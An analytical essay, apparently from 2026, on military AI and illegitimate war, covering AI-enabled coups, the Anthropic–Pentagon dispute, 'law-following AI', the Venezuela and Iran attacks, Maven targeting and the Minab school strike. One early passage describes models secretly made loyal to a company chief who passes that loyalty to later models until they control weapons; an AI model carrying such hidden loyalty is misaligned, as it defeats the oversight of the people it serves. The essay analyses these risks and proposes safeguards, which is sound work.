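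In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study how a few people, or just one, could use AI to seize a state. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has always limited what rulers can do. An AI workforce need not share that reluctance. Their argument concerns the extreme case of AI systems well beyond today's, which would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and would control robots able to replace soldiers completely.

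The most direct way to stage a coup with military AI is for a head of state to insist that it obey him personally. The chief executive of an AI company could also secretly make one generation of models loyal to himself and order it to pass that loyalty on to the next, until models that secretly serve him control the army's weapons. Or a small group could keep the strongest hacking models to itself and use them to take over weapons that other people command. The group would not need to control the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough, as long as they could stop other units from intervening.

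Armies are normally cautious about weapons they cannot fully control, but Forethought expects competition between states to weaken this caution. In one of the study's scenarios, rising tension with a rival leads officials to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because the people involved pay less attention to that speculative risk than to the seemingly concrete danger of falling behind. Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfectly aligned AI suggests that the scenario is plausible.

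The Chinese Communist Party already wants a military that obeys its leadership above all else, but it has reason to doubt that its human officers always will. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Party jailed him and found other commanders, so his refusal did not prevent the massacre. But a leader who remembers that refusal might well prefer AI soldiers that cannot refuse.

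### From coups to foreign wars

Soldiers are much less willing to attack their own government or fellow citizens than to attack foreigners. French conscripts in Algeria refused to follow the generals who rebelled against Charles de Gaulle in 1961, and Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building during the coup of August 1991. In a foreign war, most soldiers obey. Replacing soldiers with AI would therefore remove a strong check on coups but a weaker one on foreign wars.

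A leader who wants a foreign war needs only AI that follows the ordinary chain of command, with no hidden loyalty to him, which is what every army wants to buy. A coup would require AI that puts him above the constitution, and somebody may notice when he asks for it. An illegal war also becomes easier after a successful coup, because the legislature and courts that might have objected no longer have any power.

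Conquest takes more force than a coup and requires some cooperation from the conquered. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that humans would refuse. One commenter replied that no number of robots could secure a country's mines against a hostile population unless the occupier was willing to kill or expel the inhabitants. Another answered that many wars now aim only to destroy the enemy's forces, so the attacker never has to occupy anything. Each seems right about a different kind of war. But the first reply is less comforting than it sounds, because robots might obey an order to kill or expel the inhabitants, which some human soldiers would refuse.

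### How much has refusal mattered?

Military law in most countries requires soldiers to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. An American court martial rejected Lieutenant William Calley's defence that he was only following orders when he murdered villagers at My Lai in 1968. The duty to refuse covers how soldiers fight, but seldom whether they fight at all. Only leaders can commit the crime of aggression, so an ordinary soldier does not commit a crime by joining an illegal war, though refusing to join usually is one.

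The US Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that the conscientious objector exemption covers only people who object to all wars. When Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to go to Iraq in 2006 because he thought the war was illegal, the military judge would not let him argue the point. Germany is a partial exception. Major Florian Pfaff refused in 2003 to work on army software that he feared would support the Iraq war, and in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that his freedom of conscience protected him. If McMahan is right that soldiers should not fight in unjust wars, most other countries punish some soldiers for doing what they ought to do.

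Mass refusal of a foreign war is rare and usually comes late. French sailors sent to fight the Bolsheviks mutinied in the Black Sea in April 1919, and France brought their ships home, though its intervention was already failing. Desertion and attacks on officers badly weakened the American army in Vietnam, but only after years of fighting. When Russia began drafting men for its war in Ukraine in September 2022, hundreds of thousands left the country, but the government raised pay and kept fighting.

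A single refusal can matter more when the person is senior and the decision is urgent. In June 1999, Russian troops reached Pristina airport in Kosovo before NATO did. Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, wanted the runways blocked, but Mike Jackson, the British general there, refused because he thought it could start a war with Russia. NATO and Russia later negotiated a settlement.

Legal doubts within the British government did not stop it from joining the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior Foreign Office lawyer, resigned because she considered the invasion a crime of aggression. Admiral Michael Boyce, the head of the armed forces, asked for an unambiguous assurance that it was lawful, and the attorney general, whose earlier advice had been equivocal, gave him one. Boyce's request shows that a government may need its officers' consent to go to war, even when they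 end up giving it. If the army had consisted of machines, the government could have invaded without giving such an assurance.

This record probably understates the value of refusal, because leaders seldom give orders they expect subordinates to reject, and historians cannot count the wars that were never proposed for that reason. Still, refusal seems to limit or shorten foreign wars more often than it prevents them. AI would do the most harm by removing the senior officers and lawyers who object before the fighting starts, while replacing infantry would matter less.

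### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can refuse too. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested the company's work on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting project, and Google let the contract lapse. Other companies took over the work, and Google now sells AI to the Pentagon again.

A much harsher dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Anthropic's language model, Claude, on its GenAI.mil platform. Officials told the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*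 (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The "supply chain risk" label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with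 the company, even business unrelated to defence.

Anthropic brought two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused one of the two laws. By then, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

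The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one on 25 September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority saw the dispute as one over an essential contract term and found no punishment of the company for its political views. The majority also noted that Claude had more than once declined tasks for government users. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly is not the kind of danger the law was written for (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

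Lin's ruling remained in force after the appeals court's decision, so Anthropic had defeated one designation but not the other. The Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools by early October, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It missed its end-of-August target because Claude was embedded in so many systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, but bases this prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings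 for the executive.

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and that the law already limits what the military may do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system that missions depend on. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call them for permission to make an exception. Needing that permission would be a serious problem if a swarm of drones was approaching a ship and only an autonomous defence could react in time.

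A supplier's veto can also obstruct a legitimate war. In 2022 Elon Musk, fearing escalation, declined to extend his Starlink satellite service to let Ukrainian sea drones attack the Russian fleet in Crimea. Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, and Musk's decision overrode its government's judgement.

Anthropic's best reply is that declining to sell something does not overrule anyone. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked. The government went much further and tried to cut the company off from unrelated customers. Anthropic warned that other firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials also told the appeals court that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors"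 (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

The democratic objection seems right when a company vetoes a use during an operation, but weak when the company states its terms openly before signing a contract. An elected government is entitled to change suppliers, but if it can also ruin a supplier for refusing, other companies will be afraid to refuse even an illegal request.

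However, neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have stopped an illegitimate war. A president could use Claude to plan an unprovoked invasion without breaking either, as long as humans chose the targets. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. The Pentagon lost some months of work because of the refusal, and rival companies supplied the replacements. A supplier's refusal will have little effect on a war unless its competitors also refuse or its product is much better than theirs.

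### Weapons that decline unlawful orders

If machines replace people who could refuse to take part, engineers could try to build machines that refuse too. In 2025, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues developed this idea as "law-following AI", AI agents that refuse to break certain important laws even when their users tell them to. Forethought also recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to take part in coups. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators make the legal judgements.

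AI systems might refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do. Most of Lieutenant William Calley's men obeyed his orders to kill civilians at My Lai, in part because soldiers fear punishment and do not want to let down their comrades. A machine has no career to protect, and engineers could test its response to thousands of illegal orders before an army used it.

But someone has to decide what the law requires of a military AI. Presidents would want it to follow the executive branch's interpretation, under which the Office of Legal Counsel approved the Maduro raid and exempted the Caribbean boat strikes from the 60-day limit. An AI trained on that office's opinions would have carried out both operations. If the developer chose the interpretation, the objection to Anthropic's terms would be stronger, because the company's opinions would be built into the weapon. Judges have a better claim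 to interpret the law, but American courts usually avoid ruling on decisions to start wars. In China, a law-following army would accept a vote for war by the legislature, which the Party controls.

It is also harder to judge whether a war is legal than whether a strike is. A drone can sometimes detect that a building is a hospital, but the legality of a war may depend on whether an enemy was about to attack when it began. The drone cannot observe that, and a leader could feed it false intelligence. Each machine may also have only a small part in the war, so software that schedules fuel deliveries could help an invasion without ever receiving an order that looked illegal.

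Domestic authority would be the easiest of the three tests to build in, because it depends partly on documents. A system could stop attacking a country after 60 days unless Congress had sent it a signed authorisation. The president's lawyers could still argue that the attacks were not "hostilities", so Congress would have to define the word first. Philosophers disagree about when a war has a just cause, and few people would want a weapon to decide.

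Mistaken refusals are another problem. Suppose commanders give 10,000 orders, of which 20 are unlawful, and the AI refuses 95% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It correctly refuses 19 orders and wrongly refuses about 100, so roughly five out of six refusals are mistakes. Commanders would soon demand a way to override the AI's refusals, and a leader could use the same override to wage an illegal war. An enemy could also learn to provoke refusals, such as by making missile launchers look like ambulances.

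A government that fears falling behind cannot easily check whether its rival's weapons ever refuse orders, and it may assume that they do not. An American developer that openly builds refusal into its models could also lose its military customers, because the appeals court counted the tasks that Claude had declined as support for excluding it. Hegseth's demand for "all lawful uses" seems to leave room for a system that declines only unlawful ones, but he also said that suppliers should have no veto.

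Forethought proposes another safeguard that does not depend on a machine's legal judgement. No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and orders should pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. The same rule could apply to orders that begin a foreign war. It would bring back people who can refuse, although a president could still appoint officials who never would. Such checks take time, which is a good reason not to require them when a ship is defending itself against missiles, but a government choosing to start a war can wait a few hours for approval.

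## The 2026 attacks on Venezuela and Iran

In early 2026 the United States attacked two countries without approval from Congress. On 3 January American forces bombed sites around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to stand trial. On 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and that war was still going on in December. The American military reportedly used AI in both operations, and there is a strong case that both broke the UN Charter. They therefore test the claim that AI makes illegitimate wars more likely, but it is hard to tell what difference AI made because American presidents were attacking weaker countries long before they had AI.

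### The raid on Caracas

The raid lasted a few hours, involved more than 150 aircraft, and killed no Americans. Venezuela's interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, said about 100 people died, and Cuba said it had lost 32 soldiers and intelligence officers.

The Trump administration called the raid a law enforcement operation in which soldiers protected the people arresting an indicted drug trafficker. The UN Charter's ban on force has no exception for arrests. The administration has also described drug trafficking as an attack on Americans, but few lawyers outside the administration accept that selling drugs is an armed attack. A more promising defence would have been that Maduro stole the 2024 election and that the real winner could therefore invite foreign troops. But the administration did not rely on such an invitation, and after the raid it dealt with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez.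 President Trump also announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela for a time, which went beyond making an arrest.

Under the Office of Legal Counsel's test, the raid was too limited to count as a war, so the president could order it without Congress's approval. On 14 January the Senate voted 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, to block a resolution that would have barred further action without a vote in Congress. Republicans argued that American forces were no longer in hostilities in Venezuela. An attack that ends before Congress can debate it may therefore avoid the limits of the War Powers Resolution. If AI makes operations shorter, more of them will avoid those limits.

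The evidence that AI played any part in the raid comes from press reports citing unnamed sources. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* repeats the claim that the military used Anthropic's model Claude through an unspecified system built by the software company Palantir. Nobody has said publicly what Claude did. The raid also depended on months of spying, rehearsals in a replica of Maduro's compound, and highly trained soldiers, who took the main risks.

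In 1989, without AI, the United States invaded Panama to seize Manuel Noriega, another ruler whom American prosecutors had indicted for drug trafficking. The invasion took about 27,000 troops, and 23 American soldiers died. AI may have helped make the Caracas raid smaller and safer for Americans, but the Panama invasion shows that a president could want and carry out such an operation without AI.

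### The war with Iran

The attack on Iran was far larger than the one on Venezuela. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that by 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) puts reported deaths by mid-March at no fewer than 1,255 in Iran, over 773 in Lebanon, 12 in Israel and 17 elsewhere in the region. The total is now certainly higher.

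Trump justified the war as a response to "imminent threats" from Iran. Two days after it began, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel had been about to attack Iran and that Iran would have retaliated against American forces, so the United States struck first to reduce its losses. By this reasoning, any two allies could create a right of self-defence for each other if one planned an attack and the other treated the victim's expected retaliation as an imminent threat. Rubio's argument works only if Israel's attack was lawful, which would require an imminent Iranian attack on Israel. Iran's nuclear and missile programmes were a danger that might have grown, and a war to stop that growth is preventive.

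Defenders of the war can also argue that the February strikes continued the conflict that Israel, the United States and Iran had fought in June 2025. But a ceasefire had largely held for eight months, and Iranian and American diplomats had been negotiating. If an old conflict could excuse a new attack after such a gap, few states with a hostile neighbour would need to show that a threat was imminent.

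A UN fact-finding mission found in March that the American and Israeli attacks "run counter to the UN Charter" (Al-Monitor, 2026). In a report to the UN Human Rights Council, the special rapporteur on Iran also cited the ban on the use of force and expressed serious concern about Iran's retaliation against other countries in the region.

The war has a better claim to a just cause than to legality. Iranian security forces had been killing protesters since late December. Official figures give 3,038 dead, and the UN mission believes the true number is far higher, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Walzer would allow a war to stop a massacre, but the worst killing was in January, weeks before the bombing, when a war could only punish it. In September the mission still counted more than 70 people at imminent risk of execution,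 according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The domestic legal case for the Iran war is also weak. Congress voted before the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, but not before this one. In the first week both chambers rejected resolutions to end the war, but those votes did not authorise it. Even the Office of Legal Counsel's test is hard to satisfy when the plan involves thousands of targets and an enemy that can retaliate across the region. The 60-day limit ran out at the start of May. Raufoglu's *US Launches Fresh Strikes On Iran After Tehran Closes Strait Of Hormuz* reports that American forces launched a new wave of strikes on 12 July, after Iran had declared the strait closed. The president's lawyers could argue that each pause resets the clock, but that reading would let a president fight indefinitely by pausing every few weeks.

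Diplomacy has not ended the war. The two governments reached a preliminary deal in June, and Vance led the American team in the talks that followed in Switzerland. Trump broke off talks in August and tightened a naval blockade. Contacts through Qatar in the autumn produced revised proposals but no breakthrough, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end* (2026). By early December, the talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States was blockading Iran's ports, while Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz and attacked shipping there. On 4 December, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 by mistake. *Fighting With Iran Appears to Escalate Despite U.S. Claims of Calm* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported that American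 losses may be heavier than the government has disclosed.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The main AI system in the Iran campaign was the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven began in 2017 as software to search drone footage from the Middle East for militant hideouts. Officials have since publicly described much of how it works. CSIS adds further detail, partly from unpublished Palantir documents, which probably present the product favorably.

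In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Analysts can confirm or correct each label. Maven then puts the results on a single map, along with the positions of American forces and civilians.

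A language model lets analysts query all this material in ordinary English. According to CSIS, Claude has done this job in Maven. It can search documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections, suggest what the enemy intends and propose possible responses. Klare adds that commanders can use it to list targets of one type, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance.

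Once an officer picks a target, another algorithm lists the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, ranked by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer chooses one and orders the strike in the same program. Maven then uses drone and satellite data to display the results, and can produce a new target list from damage reports within minutes.

Humans are supposed to review every target before a strike. They can catch a mistake when they check the label or approve the attack, but both checks require time and good information. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using Maven matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If each cell had to review 1,000 targets in a day and everyone worked twelve hours, the larger cell would have 24 hours of staff time per target and the smaller one about 14 minutes.

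That comparison exaggerates the haste, since planners prepare many fixed targets long before a war and the old staff spent much of their time moving data between machines. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said his people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If so, the larger cell would have given each target about 43 minutes of analysis. The smaller cell would still have less time than that for each target, even if its staff did nothing but analysis.

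The software also makes mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. The current version is probably much better, but the Pentagon has not published a comparable test of it.

### Did AI affect the decision to attack?

There is no public evidence that an AI system recommended either attack or that Trump consulted one. His stated reasons were drugs, missiles, nuclear weapons and the nature of the two governments. A president could have given most of those reasons at any time in the past twenty years.

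AI may have influenced the decision on Iran less directly, by making victory look easy. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Leaders who make this mistake overestimate p, the chance of winning in the earlier arithmetic on the costs of war. If a leader expects a war to cost him 30 and thinks he has a 40% chance of winning, victory must be worth at least 75 for him to fight. If AI software convinces him that his chance is 80%, victory need only be worth 37.5.

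This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened. The recent quick success in Caracas might have encouraged Trump whatever software his planners used. American leaders were also confident in 2003, when an officer might have had to compare printouts to combine two intelligence sources. The war has at least corrected the mistake. Trump and Vance have acknowledged that it probably contributed to Republican losses in the November midterm elections. Voters punished Republicans for the war even though few American soldiers had died, but only after it had lasted eight months.

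### Did AI make the campaign possible?

American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS describes this as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven existed. If that is right, AI let the United States attempt an opening attack on a scale that no earlier president could have ordered.

CSIS does not give the earlier figure behind its comparison. In 1991 the American-led coalition attacked about 150 targets in Iraq on the first day, which would make the increase about sevenfold. But most bombs in 1991 were unguided, and a crew might need several to destroy one building, whereas a modern bomber can hit many separate targets in one flight. Israel's air force was also fighting over Iran from the first hours. Maven contributed to the increase, but these figures are not enough to determine how much. The claim that language models made targeting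 five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, comes from one anonymous official.

The later figures suggest that finding targets soon stopped being the main difficulty. If American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day and 13,000 in 38 days, they averaged about 325 a day after the first. Unnamed sources also said that by July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had told Washington that he had mostly run out of targets. But Iran had not given in. Khamenei's son had replaced him, and Iranian forces could still threaten ships in the strait.

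Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer at Georgia Tech, argues that success or failure in war usually depends on people, not machines. In earlier work with the economist Avi Goldfarb, he argued that because AI makes prediction easier, it makes good data and sound judgement about what to aim for more valuable, and people must supply both. The attacks on Iran fit this argument well. Maven could predict which buildings held missiles, but someone still had to judge whether destroying them would make Iran's leaders concede, and that judgement was wrong.

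Lindsay's view seems closer to the truth for this war, since the United States fought a six-week air campaign against Iraq in 1991 with almost no AI. With Maven, a campaign that once occupied thousands of planners may now need far fewer, which matters to a government that wants to fight two wars at once or has few trained staff. Having fewer planners also means that fewer people see the plans and can object to them. A poorer or less experienced military that acquired such a system could gain more from it than the United States did.

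### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials say it killed 156 people, including 120 children, and other counts are as high as about 175. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of it. Within days, Human Rights Watch (2026) called the attack unlawful and asked for a war crimes investigation.

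According to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, American intelligence maps did not show that the building had become a school, and the building ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Unnamed officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who likewise blamed people working with outdated information. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. The Decoder describes flaws in the databases behind the target lists and says the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Other press accounts, also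 citing American officials, mention ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

The UN mission published its own findings on 17 September. It concluded that the strike was aimed at the school building, which ruled out a stray missile or collateral damage from a strike on the compound. American forces had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there and did not properly verify it. The mission called this reckless and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about a strike that killed 22 people at a sports complex in Lamerd. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. The White House dismissed the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. News accounts of the report do not mention AI.

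The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its own investigation. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. Until it does, nearly everything known about AI's part in the strike comes from a preliminary assessment and anonymous officials, some of whom have an interest in blaming the AI and others in defending it.

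Outdated maps have led to civilian deaths before. In 1999 American bombers destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had confused it with a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have caught the mistake were out of date. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike in the same country that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

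Crootof is right that the institution is responsible, but AI could still have made the failure more likely. If one target in 1,000 is really a school, a clinic or a home, a campaign against 1,300 targets would hit about one by mistake, and a campaign against 13,000 would hit about 13, even if the software were equally accurate in both. If reviewers also have less time for each target, they will catch fewer of the mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up errors that begin with unchallenged assumptions.

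Better software could also have saved the school. An automatic check against public maps might have flagged it for human review. Lewis says militaries rarely get such features because they rarely ask for them. According to Airwars, the Pentagon has admitted to only one civilian casualty from the February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria, the first for which it publicly acknowledged using Maven's algorithms. Local reports said up to three people died. AI targeting makes disasters like Minab more likely when commanders value the number of strikes above the checks on each one, but it does not have to produce them.

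None of this changes whether the war was legitimate, because the attack on Iran would have violated the UN Charter even if every missile had hit a military target.

### What did rivalry with China have to do with it?

Neither Venezuela nor Iran rivals the United States in AI, but China was the largest buyer of both countries' oil. In its national security strategy of December 2025, the administration promised to keep outside competitors from controlling important assets in the Western Hemisphere. The day after Maduro's capture, Rubio said that the United States would not let rivals use the region as a base and asked why China needed Venezuela's oil. Rivalry with China was therefore probably one motive for the raid, though it was an older kind of rivalry, over oil and influence. Its role in the Iran war is less clear. American and Israeli hostility to Iran's government goes back to 1979, and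 a president concerned mainly with China had good reason not to spend months firing missiles he might need in a war over Taiwan.

Rivalry with China could also have contributed by leading the United States to fund the AI tools used in the attacks. Maven is a poor example, since its builders first designed it for wars against militants. The Pentagon has since expanded its plans for Maven, and its 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system as part of an effort to connect sensors and weapons across all the services. Competition with China is a major reason for that effort, but most of the money came too late to affect the decisions of early 2026. The two attacks are therefore only weak evidence that an AI race with China has already caused an illegitimate war.

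The attacks may affect the military AI race more than the race affected the attacks. The speed with which American precision weapons defeated Iraq in 1991 shocked China's leaders, who rewrote their military strategy two years later to prepare for high-technology wars. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, criticised the unrestricted military use of AI and warned of a future like the film *The Terminator*. His statement was aimed at Washington and is weak evidence of what Chinese officers think, since the PLA was already trying to buy its own targeting software.

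There is little public evidence of what those officers have concluded, and the campaigns could support opposite lessons. The first day in Iran would encourage believers in system destruction, because American forces concentrated on command posts and air defences and hit them very quickly. The next nine months should worry them, because Iran kept fighting after its leader was gone and thousands of targets had been hit. Chinese planners might conclude from Caracas that a quick raid could remove Taiwan's government, but Tehran would force them to consider what would happen if the raid succeeded and the war continued.

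## Preventive war to stop a rival's AI

The United States attacked Iran partly to stop its nuclear and missile programmes from growing. Similar reasoning about AI could lead to a much larger war. If Chinese leaders believed that an American company was a year away from superintelligence, and that Washington could then dictate terms to them, they might want to attack first. American leaders might think the same about a Chinese project. Either war would be preventive, since the country that started it would not be facing an imminent attack.

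### Why states fight when a deal would be better

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 1, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.5 on average to the stronger state and 0.3 to the weaker. Any split that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on such a split.

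Part of his answer is that governments keep secrets and have reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders believed that Japan would not dare. Japan could not correct them without giving away its plans. AI makes such secrets easier to keep. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that analysts can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but cannot easily tell what algorithms it is running.

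States can also fight when neither is hiding anything from the other, because of a commitment problem. A state cannot credibly promise not to use its future power. A rising state might sincerely offer its rival generous terms forever, but once it is stronger it can demand better ones, and no court can hold it to the old deal. The declining state foresees this and may prefer to fight now. Fearon stresses that it need not expect a later attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, and Russia could not commit itself to holding back. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

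*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a shift in power leads to preventive war only if it is large and fast. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep its rival from attacking by making small concessions over time. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in a single period outweighs what the two sides together would lose by fighting. Economic growth rarely changes the balance between great powers that quickly, but an intelligence explosion might.

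### A two-period example

Suppose two states divide a stake worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war now with probability p and a war later with probability p′, and the winner takes the whole stake from then on. War costs the declining state c, and δ is the weight it gives to the second period. If it fights now, it expects p(1 + δ) − c. If it keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 in the first period, because the rising state cannot concede more than everything. In the second period it gets only what the threat of war can still extract, which is p′ − c, or nothing if that is negative. It therefore fights now if:

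p(1 + δ) − c > 1 + δ·max(0, p′ − c)

The table gives three cases in which the state cares equally about both periods, so that δ = 1.

| Case | p | p′ | c | Value of fighting now | Value of peace | Does it fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Mild decline | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | No |
| Steep decline, nuclear retaliation | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | No |

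A cost of 0.5 is modest for a nuclear war, and any cost above 0.2 would have prevented war in the steep decline. In this example, a state with less than an even chance of winning never starts a preventive war. Real governments are not always so cautious. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, a few months after an American oil embargo, although some of its own commanders doubted it could win a long war.

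The example is too reassuring partly because it has only two periods, so a big concession in the first can make up for much of what the declining state loses in the second. Powell also analyses a version with no last period. If the states are patient and war destroys a fraction d of what they are dividing, the declining state is sure to fight once its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d), even if that chance is already poor. The fall has to exceed about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the total, and 50 points if it destroys a third. If war destroys half or more, no fall is large enough. Nuclear weapons therefore prevent war in this version too, provided that they still work.

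Doubt about AI's effect also helps to keep the peace. If the leader in the steep-decline case is unsure whether the rival's AI will matter, and expects p to stay at 0.6 if it does not, he fights only if he is more than 80% sure that it will. That threshold assumes the rival offers him the whole stake in the first period. If he thinks the chance is 50%, the rival has to give up 0.85 of the present stake to keep the peace, compared with 0.6 if nobody expected AI to matter. An American government that thought it was winning would be reluctant to concede that much, and might not know how frightened Beijing was.

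Washington could instead promise never to use its AI to threaten China's survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain why China might not believe it. A big enough lead in AI could make any penalty for breaking the promise trivial, and a president who made the promise sincerely might leave office before the United States gained that lead. They think some measures could make such promises more believable, especially if China is already unsure that the danger is real.

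### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A state that can destroy its enemy's cities can survive even if it is far weaker. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it. AI would have to remove that protection to give one country a decisive strategic advantage over another nuclear power.

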